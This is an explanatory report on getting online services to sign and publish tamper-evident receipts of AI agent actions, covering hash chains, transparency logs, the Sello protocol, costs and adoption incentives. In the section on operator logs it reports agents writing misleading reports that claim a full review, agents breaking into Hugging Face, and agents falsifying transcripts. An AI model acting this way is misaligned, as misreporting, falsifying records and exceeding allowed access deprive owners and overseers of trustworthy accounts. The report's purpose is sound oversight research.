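# Getting online services to sign and publish records of AI agent activity

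## Why an agent's own logs are not enough

An AI agent is software that carries out tasks by calling tools and services, usually with a language model choosing each step. When a person asks an agent to arrange a trip, it may make dozens of calls to other companies' computers before returning an itinerary and a short account of how it arrived at it. To find out later what happened in those calls, people check a log, which is a file that lists events in order. In nearly every current system, the software that made the calls also wrote the log.

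The company whose service an agent uses could also record the agent's activity. If the company signs that record with its own secret key, the record becomes a receipt that neither the agent nor the people who run it can forge. The cryptography is standard, but companies lack a reason to issue receipts because they would bear the cost and others would get most of the benefit.

### One booking and the parties to it

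Suppose a traveller tells an agent to buy a refundable ticket from Lisbon to Oslo for no more than $480 in total. The agent compares fares, picks one, and sends the airline a request with the traveller's name and card details. The traveller is the owner, the person or organisation the agent acts for. The operator is the company that runs the agent and controls its computers and logs. The airline is the service, the third party that the agent calls through an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another).

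| Party | What it can see | What it can alter |
|---|---|---|
| Owner (the traveller) | The agent's report, the airline's confirmation, the card statement | Nothing in the other parties' records |
| Agent (the software) | Its instructions, the requests it sends, the replies | Its report, and often its own log file |
| Operator (the company running the agent) | Everything on its computers, including the agent's traffic | The log, the report, and requests before they leave |
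| Service (the airline) | The request as it arrived, and its own reply | Its own records |

Real bookings often involve several services. According to OAG's *June 2026* (2026), a review of airline technology, agents could search and compare fares fairly reliably but kept failing at payment until the spring of 2026. Then the travel platform Mindtrip, working with Sabre and PayPal, launched a product that covers the whole purchase. Here Mindtrip is the operator, the airline seat distributor Sabre and PayPal are services, and each sees a different part of the transaction.

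A service has limited information about the agents that use it. An airline, for example, never receives the owner's instructions, so it cannot tell a mistaken purchase from an intended one, and it may not know that software is making the request. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) points out that an agent that logs in with valid credentials and does not identify itself looks to the platform like a malicious bot. Of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), only seven came with published, stable identifiers and network addresses that a website could check. One, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests. The signature shows who sent a request, but not what the service did with it. Some services don't want agents as customers. On 11 November 2026, United Airlines banned agents from booking for travellers, citing security risks and possible breaches of federal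 rules, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*.

Suppose the Oslo booking goes wrong. The card statement shows $515, and the ticket turns out to be non-refundable. The agent may have misread its instructions, the operator's software may have rewritten the request (perhaps because the operator earns more on that fare), or the airline may have sold something other than what the agent ordered. The operator's log contains a request for a refundable fare, the airline's database contains a request for a non-refundable one, and either company could have edited its copy after the complaint. If the airline had signed a receipt at the time of the call and delivered it to the owner, the airline could not have changed its version later, and the operator could not have made up a competing one.

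Confirmation emails and card statements already give travellers much of what they need to check a simple purchase, but they cover only completed sales. The agent's owner gets no email when a service refuses a request, or when the agent sends a passport number to the wrong site. An agent with access to the owner's inbox can also delete the emails that do arrive.

### What the operator's log is worth

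An owner ordinarily reads the agent's own report, which leaves out most of what the agent did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that across 5,115 sessions with developers, reports mentioned 9.4% of the agents' actions. Much of this is due to brevity, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. The results in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) are harder to excuse. Agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs, and most of those runs (59 to 96%, depending on the model) ended in a misleading report that either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files.

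The operator's log is much fuller than the airline's records and more useful for finding out why an agent chose a particular fare, because only the operator's side holds the prompts and the intermediate reasoning. But it is weak evidence when the agent or the operator is at fault. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) explains that the code that misbehaves also writes the log, and that an operator with something to hide can rewrite the log before the owner sees it. Tampering also takes little skill. Most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026).

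Entries can also be missing from a log without anyone meaning to hide them. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies harnesses, the programs that pass messages between a model and its tools and record what happened. One widely used harness, SWE-agent, rejects certain replies from the model, such as those with several tool calls, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs in one set, and the resulting records looked complete and orderly. The researchers also had a language model search the source code of sixteen agent frameworks for any record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Neither that model nor one from another vendor found any.

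In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. Most of the transcripts may well have been sound, but a reader who had only the agents' records would have had trouble telling which ones. Hugging Face's security monitoring caught the intrusion, and its staff rebuilt the timeline from more than 17,000 recorded events. But when the company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it still could not tell which model was driving the agents or who was responsible.

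Official guidance still focuses mainly on logs kept on the operator's side. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for agent developers to build logging into their systems and for deployers to protect the logs against tampering. Its guidance on auditability assigns no role in this to the services that agents call. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), Booth, Fisher and colleagues at the US standards agency NIST asked the public how agents could log their actions in a "tamper-proof and verifiable manner". They limited their planned project to agents inside businesses and left out external agents from untrusted sources.

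### Hashes, signatures and transparency logs

A hash is a short code that a fixed calculation produces from a piece of data, and changing the data changes the code. To protect a whole log, a system can calculate each entry's hash from both the entry and the previous entry's hash, which makes a hash chain.

As a simplified example, suppose the agent's log lists three charges to the traveller's card: $420 for the fare, $60 for a seat and $35 for a bag. A code for the log starts at 1. For each charge, the previous code is multiplied by 7, the amount is added, and the last three digits are kept. The traveller's accountant writes down the final code, 378, on the day of the booking. Later the operator changes the seat price to $20, which brings the total under the $480 limit.

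| Original entry | Code | Altered log | Recomputed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fare, $420 | 427 | Fare, $420 | 427 |
| Seat, $60 | 049 | Seat, $20 | 009 |
| Bag, $35 | 378 | Bag, $35 | 098 |

The recomputed chain ends in 098, but the accountant has 378, and the mismatch reveals the edit. A forger could get around this simplified scheme by also changing the bag to $315, which brings the last code back to 378. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a different input that gives the same code.

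Real logs have the same two weaknesses as this toy example. If nobody outside the operator had kept the final code, the operator could have changed the seat price and recalculated everything after it. If the agent had never logged the seat, the chain would have been 427, 024, and it would have passed every check.

To sign a record digitally, the signer combines the record's hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed that exact record, but not that the record is true. Dai and colleagues gave one harness a hash chain over its own log, then made it falsify the log, omitting the model's reply in 14 runs and adding an invented sentence in 14 others. The chain verified in all 28 runs, although a ledger that the researchers kept outside the harness revealed every falsification.

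Chains and signatures do not guarantee completeness, meaning that no record is missing. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example in which a firm's signed and chained agent log lists three emails with attachments sent outside the firm. The log passes every check, but the firm's mail gateway, which other staff run, shows four such emails. The paper's proof considers two possible histories with identical agent logs. In one of them, the agent also sent an email that broke the rules and left it out of the log. Any method that reads only the log must give the same verdict on both histories, so the log alone can never establish that the agent obeyed the rules.

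Zhao's case also shows that a second record may not settle who acted. The fourth email came from an account that a person could also have used, so the gateway's entry does not establish that the agent sent it. A receipt has the same limitation when the service cannot tell which agent called. Receipts from a minority of services would still be useful, because one well-attested action can be enough to show that an agent broke a rule, provided that any approval that might excuse the action would also be on record. Showing that the agent always followed the rule would require evidence covering every action.

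A transparency log is a public list that many parties can add to but nobody can quietly revise. The log's keeper hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on until one code, the root, represents the entire list. Someone holding a receipt needs about twenty intermediate codes to confirm that it is in a list of a million entries. In the design Figuera uses, independent witnesses countersign the root so the keeper cannot silently rewrite old entries. Again, these checks don't show that the records are complete, because a keeper who returns ten receipts when twenty exist passes every check on the ten.

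### Logging, signing and publishing

"Keeping records" of agents may mean any of three things, and a service can do one without the others.

Logging an agent's request is the least a service can do. An airline, for example, records the request for its own purposes, such as billing or fraud control. The agent's owner may ask to see the entry, but the airline can refuse, or change the entry before showing it.

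A service that signs a record for a customer gives the customer a copy that the service cannot later disown. Some companies already do this. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has a product called CloudTrail that logs the API calls made in a customer's account. If the customer turns on an optional feature, they can detect whether anyone has modified or deleted a log file since delivery, according to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*. AWS delivers digest files containing the logs' fingerprints to the customer's own storage and signs them with a private key that it holds. AWS's *Custom implementations of CloudTrail log file integrity validation* gives the procedure. This does not require a public list. However, it may not help the owner of an agent, because the account holder who receives the signed files may well be the operator, who cannot forge them but can withhold them.

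Publishing puts the record, or a coded form of it, where outsiders can find it even if the operator would rather withhold it. It also fixes a date that the service cannot change. But publishing creates a privacy problem, since few travellers want their bookings on a public list. Sello, the protocol that Figuera proposes, therefore encrypts each receipt so that only the owner can read it.

### Who pays and who benefits

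Services keep logs because they need the information themselves, and AWS signs records for customers who already pay it. The incentive to issue receipts to the owners of agents is weaker. An airline that did so would have to build the system, guard its signing keys and answer questions about what it had signed, and a customer could one day use the receipts as evidence against it. In return it would mainly get a better answer to false complaints, though its ordinary logs already help with those. The owner would gain far more, as would an auditor testing an operator's claims or a company that an agent had harmed and that had no dealings with the airline, but none of them is obliged to pay the airline for the receipts. Figuera asks why any service would issue Sello receipts in 2026, answers "they wouldn't", and puts adoption at zero.

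There are four main views of what could change that. The first is that companies controlling access to users or agents should turn away services that do not sign. The second is that legislators or regulators should require signed records by law. The third is that services will sign for commercial reasons, either because payment systems will settle a transaction only if there is a receipt or because customers will pay more to deal with services that issue receipts. The fourth is that someone else can make an independent record without the service's consent, as Dai and colleagues did by logging the traffic between the harness and the model.

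## How a service signs a record, and what it costs

Figuera published Sello, the fullest design for receipts, in June 2026 along with working code. If the airline in the Oslo booking used Sello, it would check the agent's permission, handle the request, and write a short record of what it had received and sent back. After encrypting the record so that only the traveller could read it, the airline would sign it and send it to a public log. The traveller could later fetch the record from the log and check it.

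### From the agent's call to the owner's copy

The agent presents an authorization token, a small signed file that specifies what the agent may do. The airline first checks the issuer's signature on the token. The token also contains the owner's public encryption key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only the owner can decrypt. The airline therefore doesn't need to keep a directory of customers' keys, and the issuer's signature prevents the agent from substituting a different key. Figuera searched the existing token standards and found nothing similar. The owner must trust the issuer, because if an operator could obtain tokens containing its own key, the airline would unknowingly encrypt the receipts to the operator.

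The airline then carries out the request or refuses it, and writes a receipt with these parts.

| Part | Size | Contents | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Header | 112 bytes | Identifier of the service's signing key, hash of the agent's token, address of the log | Anyone |
| Encrypted body | 282 bytes | The service's timestamp, the type of action, a hash of the request and a hash of the reply | The owner |
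| Signature and packaging | 73 bytes | The service's signature over the header and the encrypted body | Anyone can check it |

The body of the receipt for the Oslo ticket holds hashes, so the traveller will not find the word "non-refundable" in it. To settle the dispute, someone has to produce the request itself. If the airline's copy hashes to the value in the receipt and the operator's copy does not, the airline's copy is the one the airline signed for at the time of the call. If neither company produces a matching copy, the traveller can show only that the airline recorded some call of that type.

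A hash still ties the receipt to the details of the request, a link that some other record formats lack. Zhao examined AIMS, a draft standard for agent authorization. Its minimum audit fields include the action an agent requested but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email.

Next, the airline sends the receipt to a log named in the token, or to one it chooses if none is named. The log adds the receipt and returns an inclusion proof, the set of intermediate codes that connects the receipt to the log's root. The airline can answer the agent immediately and submit the receipt in the background, but a receipt still in the queue when a server crashes may never reach the log.

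To find the receipt, the traveller's software hashes a copy of the token and asks each log for entries with that hash in the header. For each entry it then checks that:

- the address in the header is that of the log that supplied the entry;
- the inclusion proof leads to a root that the witnesses countersigned;
- the key identifier belongs to the airline in a registry of services, and the airline's signature is valid;
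- the body decrypts with the owner's private key.

A receipt that fails any of these checks does not count. The search also finds only calls made with the token the traveller has, so it would miss any calls the agent made with a second token obtained without the traveller's knowledge, or by logging in with an ordinary password. A traveller who loses the private key can no longer read any past receipt.

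### Why revocation goes by the log's time

Airlines replace their signing keys from time to time, and thieves may steal one. After an airline revokes a key, the receipts it already signed with that key should remain valid, but anything a thief signs with it later should be rejected. The date inside a receipt doesn't help tell them apart, because whoever holds the key can write any date there.

Suppose a thief copies the airline's key on 3 March and the airline revokes it on 5 March. In April the thief signs a receipt for a booking supposedly made in February. The traveller's software rejects the receipt because it was not logged until April, after the airline revoked the key. The airline's genuine receipts from February still pass because they were logged that month.

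Under this rule, forgeries that reach the log between 3 and 5 March pass every check. Owners may also use a stored copy of the registry for up to 24 hours, so some could accept a forgery for up to a day after the revocation. If the airline submits receipts in the background, a genuine receipt that was still in the queue on 5 March would fail.

The rule has a close precedent in Sigstore, a free service for signing software, although Figuera presents it as new to transparency logs and agent receipts. Sigstore uses certificates that expire quickly. To decide whether a certificate was valid when someone signed with it, Sigstore's software uses either the time the log added the signature or a timestamp from a trusted outside service.

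Sigstore's log, Rekor, is also the public log that Sello's code can search. According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, the new version no longer returns signed timestamps, has no search index, and has dropped support for COSE, the format of Sello's receipts. Sigstore has put the old version in maintenance mode, and it will eventually stop taking new entries. Sello would therefore need a separate source of trusted time, a new index and different packaging for its receipts, or else a log built for the purpose.

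### What the benchmark measured

Figuera timed the cryptography on one Apple M2 laptop that was also running other work. A mock log ran inside the same program, so the results exclude network time and the time a real log would take. After 500 warm-up rounds, the program created and checked receipts in runs of 10, 100 and 1,000, with ten runs at the largest size.

In those ten runs, creating a receipt took a median of about 0.45 milliseconds. The medians of the individual runs ranged from 0.449 to 0.479 milliseconds, and about one receipt in a hundred took longer than 1.5 milliseconds. Checking a receipt took 0.28 milliseconds. At a similar speed, an owner could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds. Every receipt was 467 bytes, however long the request was.

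A test on one laptop is weak evidence of how a busy data centre would perform, but processor time would become a serious objection only if the true figure were many times higher. The test's omissions matter more. The 0.45 milliseconds includes encryption, signing and adding the receipt to the mock log, but apparently not checking the agent's token, which many services already do. The program also signed with a key kept in ordinary software, where an intruder could copy it.

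### A service with 1,000 calls a second

Consider a large service that handles 1,000 agent calls a second, all day, and writes a receipt for each.

- 1,000 × 86,400 seconds = 86.4 million receipts a day
- 86.4 million × 467 bytes = about 40 GB a day
- 40 GB × 365 = about 14.7 TB a year for each copy

Creating the receipts would occupy a little less than half of one processor core. Storing a full year's receipts would cost only $118 to $339 a month. The lower figure uses the price of Wasabi, a cloud storage company, which charges $7.99 per terabyte a month after an increase in July 2026. The higher figure uses the 2026 list price of Amazon's standard storage, which Toor, of the storage vendor Cloudian, gives as $0.023 per gigabyte a month.

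Uploading the receipts one at a time would cost much more, about $158,000 a year at $0.005 per 1,000 uploads, the rate in a pricing example in AWS's *Amazon S3*. Bundling them into files of 256, as newer transparency logs do, would cut that to about $600.

The largest cost in this example is protecting the signing key. Companies often keep valuable keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs data without releasing the key, and cloud providers charge for this kind of signing per operation. Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service pricing* lists $0.03 per 10,000 signatures. In Europe, AWS charges €0.15 per 10,000 for keys of the general type that Sello uses.

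| Item, for one year | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Storage at $7.99 per TB a month | $1,400 |
| Storage at $0.023 per GB a month | $4,100 |
| Signing at $0.03 per 10,000 signatures | $95,000 |
| Signing at €0.15 per 10,000 signatures | €473,000 |

A service could reduce this cost by renting a dedicated module from Google Cloud for a flat $4.79 an hour, or $42,000 a year, if the module could keep up with 1,000 signatures a second. It could also collect a second's worth of receipts, hash them into a single root, and sign only the root, which would cut the bill to about $95 a year at Google's per-signature rate. Each receipt would then need about ten extra hashes (320 bytes) to connect it to the signed root, and Sello's current version does not sign receipts in batches. The cheapest option is to leave the key on the server, as the benchmark did, and accept a greater risk of theft.

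Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free website certificates, has run a signing service on this scale. It used to serve 84 billion signed answers a week about whether certificates were still valid. Its own machines handled 15,000 requests a second, about a tenth of the total, and caches presumably answered the rest. Let's Encrypt shut the service down in August 2025, after finding that it was expensive, caused privacy problems and used most of the capacity of its security modules. Receipts would be harder to serve in one respect, because each is different and a cache could not reuse the signature.

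### Who would pay for the log

Storage is only part of the cost of running a log, because the operator also has to accept new entries reliably and let anyone download old ones. The best comparison is the public logs of website certificates. Aas (2025) reports in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* that the annual cloud costs of Let's Encrypt's older logs were "approaching seven figures". Those logs kept each six months of data in a database of 7 to 10 TB.

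MerkleMap's *Static Certificate Transparency* disputes the figure. It puts 20 TB of storage at $27,600 a year and argues that the whole database infrastructure should cost no more than $100,000 to $200,000 on Amazon's cloud. The newer design, which keeps the log in simple files, is cheaper still. In *You Should Run a Certificate Transparency Log*, Valsorda reports running such a log for $10,000 a year, including hardware and bandwidth. Valsorda designed the new format and wants more people to adopt it, but the $10,000 figure comes from a working log that browsers trust.

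There would be far more receipts than certificates. The largest six-month section of a certificate log so far has 1.93 billion entries, and the example service alone would pass that number in 22 days. The difference in bytes is smaller because receipts are short. Six months of the service's receipts would take up 7.4 TB, while Valsorda allows 2.75 TB for a section of 2 billion certificates. If costs rose roughly in line with size, a log for one such service would cost tens of thousands of dollars a year. This is an extrapolation, since nobody has run a receipt log at that rate.

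Certificate authorities, sponsors and volunteers fund certificate logs. McPherrin (2025), in *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight*, counted over a dozen log services, most of them run by certificate authorities. Porada (2019), in *How Let's Encrypt Runs CT Logs*, reports that AWS and the certificate authority Sectigo paid a significant portion of the cost when Let's Encrypt started its log. Let's Encrypt still asks for sponsors and donations in *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs*.

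Sello does not settle who would pay for the log. The service submits the receipts, so it is the obvious party to charge, but that would add to costs it already has little reason to accept. Owners could pay through a subscription, but a log that served only paying owners would leave everyone else without receipts. An operator might offer to pay, but it would then be funding a log that holds evidence about its own conduct. Sello's documentation also allows a service to use its own log server. That may be the simplest choice, but the owner would then depend on the service to hand over receipts that could be used in a complaint against it.

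### Costs without a price list

Sello's documentation describes part of the work of adding it to a service. A developer can wrap an existing function in a line or two of code, but real use also requires a service identifier, a signing key, the token issuer's keys and the log's address. The Python kit covers only the service's side, so owners need other tools to read their receipts. The documentation lists checking live Rekor proofs and managing service identities as future work. For now, the registry that connects keys to companies is a single file signed by whoever runs it, an arrangement Figuera calls a stopgap.

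No service has yet adopted the protocol, so the staff time it would require is an inference. A company would need people to replace keys, watch for receipts that failed to reach the log, and answer customers whose receipts did not match their bookings. A service whose customers log in with passwords would first have to start issuing tokens to agents.

The legal risk of signing is also inferred. An airline that sells the wrong ticket would normally control the records of the sale until a court or regulator asked for them, but the traveller would already have a receipt. Using hashes limits the airline's exposure somewhat, because the traveller would still need the text of the request. Receipts also help companies answer false complaints. Whether signing helps or hurts a company on balance therefore depends on how often it is at fault, and companies with the most to hide would have the strongest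 reason to refuse.

Encryption deals with the most obvious threat to customers' privacy, but a risk remains because nobody can edit the public log. If someone steals a traveller's private key five years from now, they can read every receipt the traveller ever received, and the airline cannot withdraw them. Receipt designs that publish hashes without encrypting them have a more immediate problem. *XAIP Receipts* (2026), a draft of one such format, notes that hashing does not hide a value that someone can guess. A four-digit code has only 10,000 possibilities, so a computer can hash all of them almost instantly and see which one matches.

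Figuera acknowledges that Sello leaves the header readable, so anyone can see which service signed each receipt, the hash of the agent's token, and the log's address. Figuera lists these fields but doesn't discuss what outsiders could do with them. A competitor could count an airline's receipts each day to estimate how much business it gets from agents, but couldn't tell whether a particular call led to a sale. If an agent used one token with an airline, a hotel and a clinic, an outsider could see that the same unknown customer had dealt with all three. Anyone who obtained the token itself could look up its receipts. Using a separate token for each service would prevent the linking, but the owner would have more tokens to keep track of.

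### What a receipt cannot show

Sello produces a receipt only when an agent calls a service that signs. An owner who finds nothing in the log cannot tell whether the agent was idle or used only services that don't sign. Figuera calls this the suppression attack and offers a partial remedy. The token would name a few services that had to publish a "heartbeat" receipt at regular intervals, whether or not the agent called them, and a missing heartbeat would be a warning. The operator might be able to block the heartbeats, so Figuera suggests sending some of them straight to the owner. If one service published a heartbeat every ten seconds for each of 10,000 agents, it would add 86.4 million receipts a day, as many as the large service in the example generates. Heartbeats would also reveal nothing about calls to services the token doesn't name.

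The service may also be dishonest. The airline and the operator could agree to invent a booking or misdescribe a real one, and the receipt would pass every check. The owner's best defence is to compare receipts from different companies. A real ticket purchase usually involves a payment company too, so an airline receipt with no matching payment would be suspicious. This comparison only works if the payment company also signs receipts and is not part of the scheme. A service can also sign the same event twice to make one action look like two. Sello treats receipts as duplicates if they have the same token, action and hashes and are dated to the same second, but a copy dated one second later would not count as a duplicate and would at most look suspicious.

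Finally, the log may fail to return receipts that it holds. Its operator might withhold them, its search index might have missed them, or the owner might have searched the wrong log. Figuera describes three ways to make the results more complete, at very different costs.

The log could sign a statement that its answer included every matching receipt up to a certain point. If the owner later found that a receipt had been left out, the statement would at least be evidence against the log. Sigstore plans to go further by giving its new log a search index that outsiders can verify, run as a separate service.

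Alternatively, the owner could download the entire log and search it. At AWS's rate of $0.09 per gigabyte, this would cost the example service about $3.60 a day, or $1,300 a year, for a traveller who might have a dozen receipts. If 10,000 owners did this, it would cost about $13 million a year before any discounts, far more than everything else in the example.

The third option is for the service to send each receipt to several independent logs, so that hiding it would require all of their operators to cooperate. Each extra copy would add only $1,400 to $4,100 a year in storage at the prices above, plus the cost of running another log. This looks like the most practical of Figuera's options, but it doesn't help if the service never submits the receipt.

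Numbering the receipts could expose some of those omissions. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for recording the activity of groups of agents, has independent recorders number the entries on each channel they watch, so that a missing entry leaves a gap. *Agent Action Receipts* (Sahu, 2026), another draft, combines sequence numbers with an independent keeper of the log. If the airline numbered its receipts for each token, a traveller who received numbers 1, 2 and 4 would know to ask about number 3. But the traveller would not notice a missing receipt until a later one arrived, and the airline could hide a call by not giving it a number.

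## The view that platforms controlling access should require signing

An airline that can hide a call by leaving it unnumbered can also decline to sign anything, and so far it has little reason to sign. A platform that controls access could give it a reason. If the most popular agents booked only with airlines that signed receipts, an airline would sign to keep the bookings, whatever it thought of receipts.

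The argument for this view comes from the history of internet security. Engineers have designed many protocols (agreed rules for how computers communicate) that would make the internet safer if everyone used them. Companies have often declined to adopt them first because, as with receipts, most of the benefit would go to others. On this view, persuasion and good design rarely solve that problem, so someone who controls access has to turn away companies that don't adopt the protocols.

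### Why protocols stall

In *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) model the problem mathematically. Adopting a protocol has a cost c_i and a benefit b_i(A) for user *i*, where A is the set of users who have adopted it. The benefit never falls as A grows. Each user adopts once b_i(A) exceeds c_i, and loses nothing by waiting until then.

Suppose ten companies would each pay $5 to adopt a protocol, and each would gain $1 for every other company that used it. If all ten adopted, each would gain $9 and come out $4 ahead. But the first company to adopt would gain nothing, so none would start. The tipping point is six adopters: if someone got six companies to adopt, the other four would follow without any pressure, since each would gain at least $6.

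Ozment and Schechter describe six ways to reach such a point. A government or industry body can order everyone to adopt, or order only some. Designers can bundle the protocol with something people already want, or make it useful inside a single organisation. Companies can agree to adopt together, and someone can subsidise the cost.

SSH, a secure tool for controlling a distant computer, largely replaced telnet, an older and less secure tool, without a gatekeeper requiring the change. *Lessons from the Success of SSH*, by Rosasco and Larochelle, found that SSH did the same job as telnet, was easier to use, and did not depend much on how many others had switched. An organisation that moved its own staff to SSH got nearly the whole benefit at once.

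Receipts are probably harder to get adopted than the protocol in the ten-company example, and they are certainly harder than SSH. An airline gains almost nothing when a hotel chain starts signing, because the traveller gets the benefit of both companies' receipts. Unless customers come to expect receipts everywhere, there may be no tipping point, and a gatekeeper would have to keep pressuring every service.

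The Internet Architecture Board, a committee that advises on the development of internet standards, has drawn similar lessons. Its consensus, set out in *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (Thaler, 2017), is that change is easiest when each party that bears a burden also benefits. Where that isn't so, planners can reward adopters, reduce their burden, impose burdens on those who hold out, or limit the protocol to cases where everyone involved gains. Thaler also warns that planners can fall into "wishful thinking" about other people's incentives.

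Partial mandates have a mixed record. Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic and lets a browser check a site's identity. Merchants and banks complied, but hardly anyone else adopted it. In 2006 Ozment and Schechter counted fewer than 300,000 certificates in use, compared with 40 million registered names ending in .com.

They expected government requirements, bundling and subsidised software to make DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the system that translates website names into network addresses, widely used. That forecast was too optimistic. In June 2022, only about 6% of the million most popular domains had it fully in place, according to NLnet, a foundation that funds internet projects. NLnet blames this largely on an awkward setup step: the domain's operator has to pass a key to the registry above it, often by hand. So refusing to deal with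 services that don't sign may not be enough if signing is also awkward to set up.

### When a service would sign

A simple model shows what a gatekeeper adds. A service signs when

private benefit + profit lost if refused > running cost + expected legal cost.

The private benefit is what the service itself gains from receipts, such as a quicker answer to false complaints. The lost profit excludes customers who would reach the service another way. The expected legal cost is the chance that a receipt helps someone win a claim, multiplied by the size of the claim.

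The figures below are invented. In the first column, an airline earns $5 million a year from bookings by one platform's agents. If the platform refused to deal with the airline, 80% of those travellers would book with it some other way, so the airline would lose $1 million a year. The second airline has the same business but often sells the wrong ticket. The third service is a small hotel-booking site that earns $40,000 a year through the platform and would lose a fifth of that.

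| Invented figures, per year | Careful airline | Careless airline | Small hotel site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private benefit | $50,000 | $50,000 | $1,000 |
| Profit lost if refused | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $8,000 |
| Running cost | $300,000 | $300,000 | $15,000 |
| Expected legal cost | $400,000 | $2,000,000 | $2,000 |
| Total for signing | $1,050,000 | $1,050,000 | $9,000 |
| Total against signing | $700,000 | $2,300,000 | $17,000 |
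| Does it sign? | Yes | No | No |

Signing would bring the careful airline $50,000 and cost it $700,000, so it would not sign unless the platform required it. With that requirement, the airline signs if refusing would lose it more than $650,000, or 13% of its profit from the platform. If nine in ten travellers would book on the airline's website instead, the loss would be too small to make it sign. The platform's power therefore depends less on how many people use it than on how many would give up a purchase, or buy from a competitor, if their agent could not complete it.

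The careless airline declines to sign because receipts would cost it too much in court. An owner would partly want this, since the rule would steer agents away from the worst companies. But it would also steer them away from the hotel site, which has done nothing wrong and cannot afford to sign. If another company offered to run the whole system for $5,000 a year, the site's costs would fall to $7,000 and it would sign. Without cheap signing software, a refusal rule would mostly favour large companies.

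A threat to keep agents away would have no effect on services that make no profit from them, such as United Airlines, which has already banned agents from booking.

### When a gatekeeper would refuse

Requiring signatures also has drawbacks for the gatekeeper, which Ozment and Schechter explain with an email example. Bob receives an unsigned message that appears to come from Alice. It may be a forgery, or Alice may never sign her messages. If Bob accepts unsigned messages, signatures do little to protect him, but if he rejects them, he loses touch with everyone who hasn't adopted signing. That loss shrinks as more people sign, and Bob will start rejecting unsigned messages only when it is smaller than the benefit of rejecting them.

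An agent platform faces the same choice with services. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a platform has 10 million users and makes $20 a year from each, or $200 million in total. If it refused services that account for 10% of its use, 3% of users would leave, costing it $6 million a year. If every service signed, the platform would gain $6 million a year from fewer disputes and greater trust. If signing services accounted for half of all use, it would gain $3 million a year.

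| Share of use at services that sign | Gain from receipts | Loss from departing users | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $3.0m | $30.0m | −$27.0m |
| 80% | $4.8m | $12.0m | −$7.2m |
| 90% | $5.4m | $6.0m | −$0.6m |
| 95% | $5.7m | $3.0m | +$2.7m |

The platform breaks even when signing services account for about 91% of use. It doesn't have to wait for that share to sign voluntarily, as long as they would sign by the deadline. But it has to predict how services would respond to the threat of refusal, and they have to believe it would carry the threat out. An airline that expects the platform to back down will wait. The exact numbers mean little, but zero adoption is so far below any plausible threshold that no platform would want to announce a broad refusal tomorrow.

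A platform would lose fewer users by warning them about services that don't sign than by refusing those services. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, suggest that a certification system could warn people and other agents away from an agent that lacks certain safeguards, much as browsers flag websites that don't use HTTPS. Their proposal would flag agents, but a platform could flag services in the same way. If a warning drove off only a tenth as many users as a refusal, the platform would break even at 50% signing. But a warning also puts less pressure on the service. The careful airline would ignore a warning that cost it $100,000 in profit instead of $1 million.

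A platform could instead refuse services that don't sign, but only in one category. If flights made up 4% of use and no airline signed, the platform would lose $2.4 million, compared with $60 million if it refused every service. Each airline would still be refused outright if it didn't sign. This is close to Thaler's advice to narrow the range of uses. The platform would start with purchases for which a receipt is more useful than usual, and could leave services such as weather until later.

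Competition between platforms makes this harder, because users whose agent won't book with their favourite airline can switch to another agent that will. Thaler describes companies with the same fear of losing customers to each other during a change of protocol, and recommends that an outside body get them to move at the same time. The Internet Society did this in 2012 for World IPv6 Launch, when companies switched on a newer system of internet addresses together. In the invented example, if rival platforms adopted the rule together and only 1% of users left for each 10% of use refused, the break-even point would fall from 91% to 77%. But rivals who jointly agreed to shut out suppliers might face scrutiny from competition authorities.

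Before refusing access to services that don't sign, platforms could make receipts more useful by showing owners when to expect one. Ozment and Schechter proposed something similar for email, where each domain would publish a signed statement that it authenticates its messages. Receivers could then reject unsigned messages from those domains and still accept them from others. A directory could mark services that promise to sign every call, so that a missing receipt from one of them would be a reason to investigate. This would work even if only one service made the promise, but it would give services no strong reason to make it.

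If signing were optional, an operator with something to hide could easily avoid receipts by directing its agents to services that don't sign. Thaler notes that when a strong and a weak protocol exist side by side, attackers can choose the weak one.

### What agent platforms require now

The companies behind agent applications are the most obvious candidates to require signing, because they already decide which services to list. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs a directory of connectors, the programs through which Claude reaches outside services. Anthropic's website, its desktop and mobile apps, and its agents Claude Code and Cowork all use this directory, so removing a connector affects all of them.

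In late November 2026, Anthropic's checklist for developers included the following requirements:

- a connector must keep tools that read data separate from tools that change it, and label them accordingly;
- every tool must work when called with valid input, and give useful error messages when it fails;
- the connector must use its developer's own API, or one that the developer legitimately passes requests on to;
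- the developer must supply a test account and public documentation.

The checklist doesn't require services to sign receipts or even to log calls. It also bars connectors that transfer money or other financial assets, so the directory excludes some of the actions for which owners would most want receipts.

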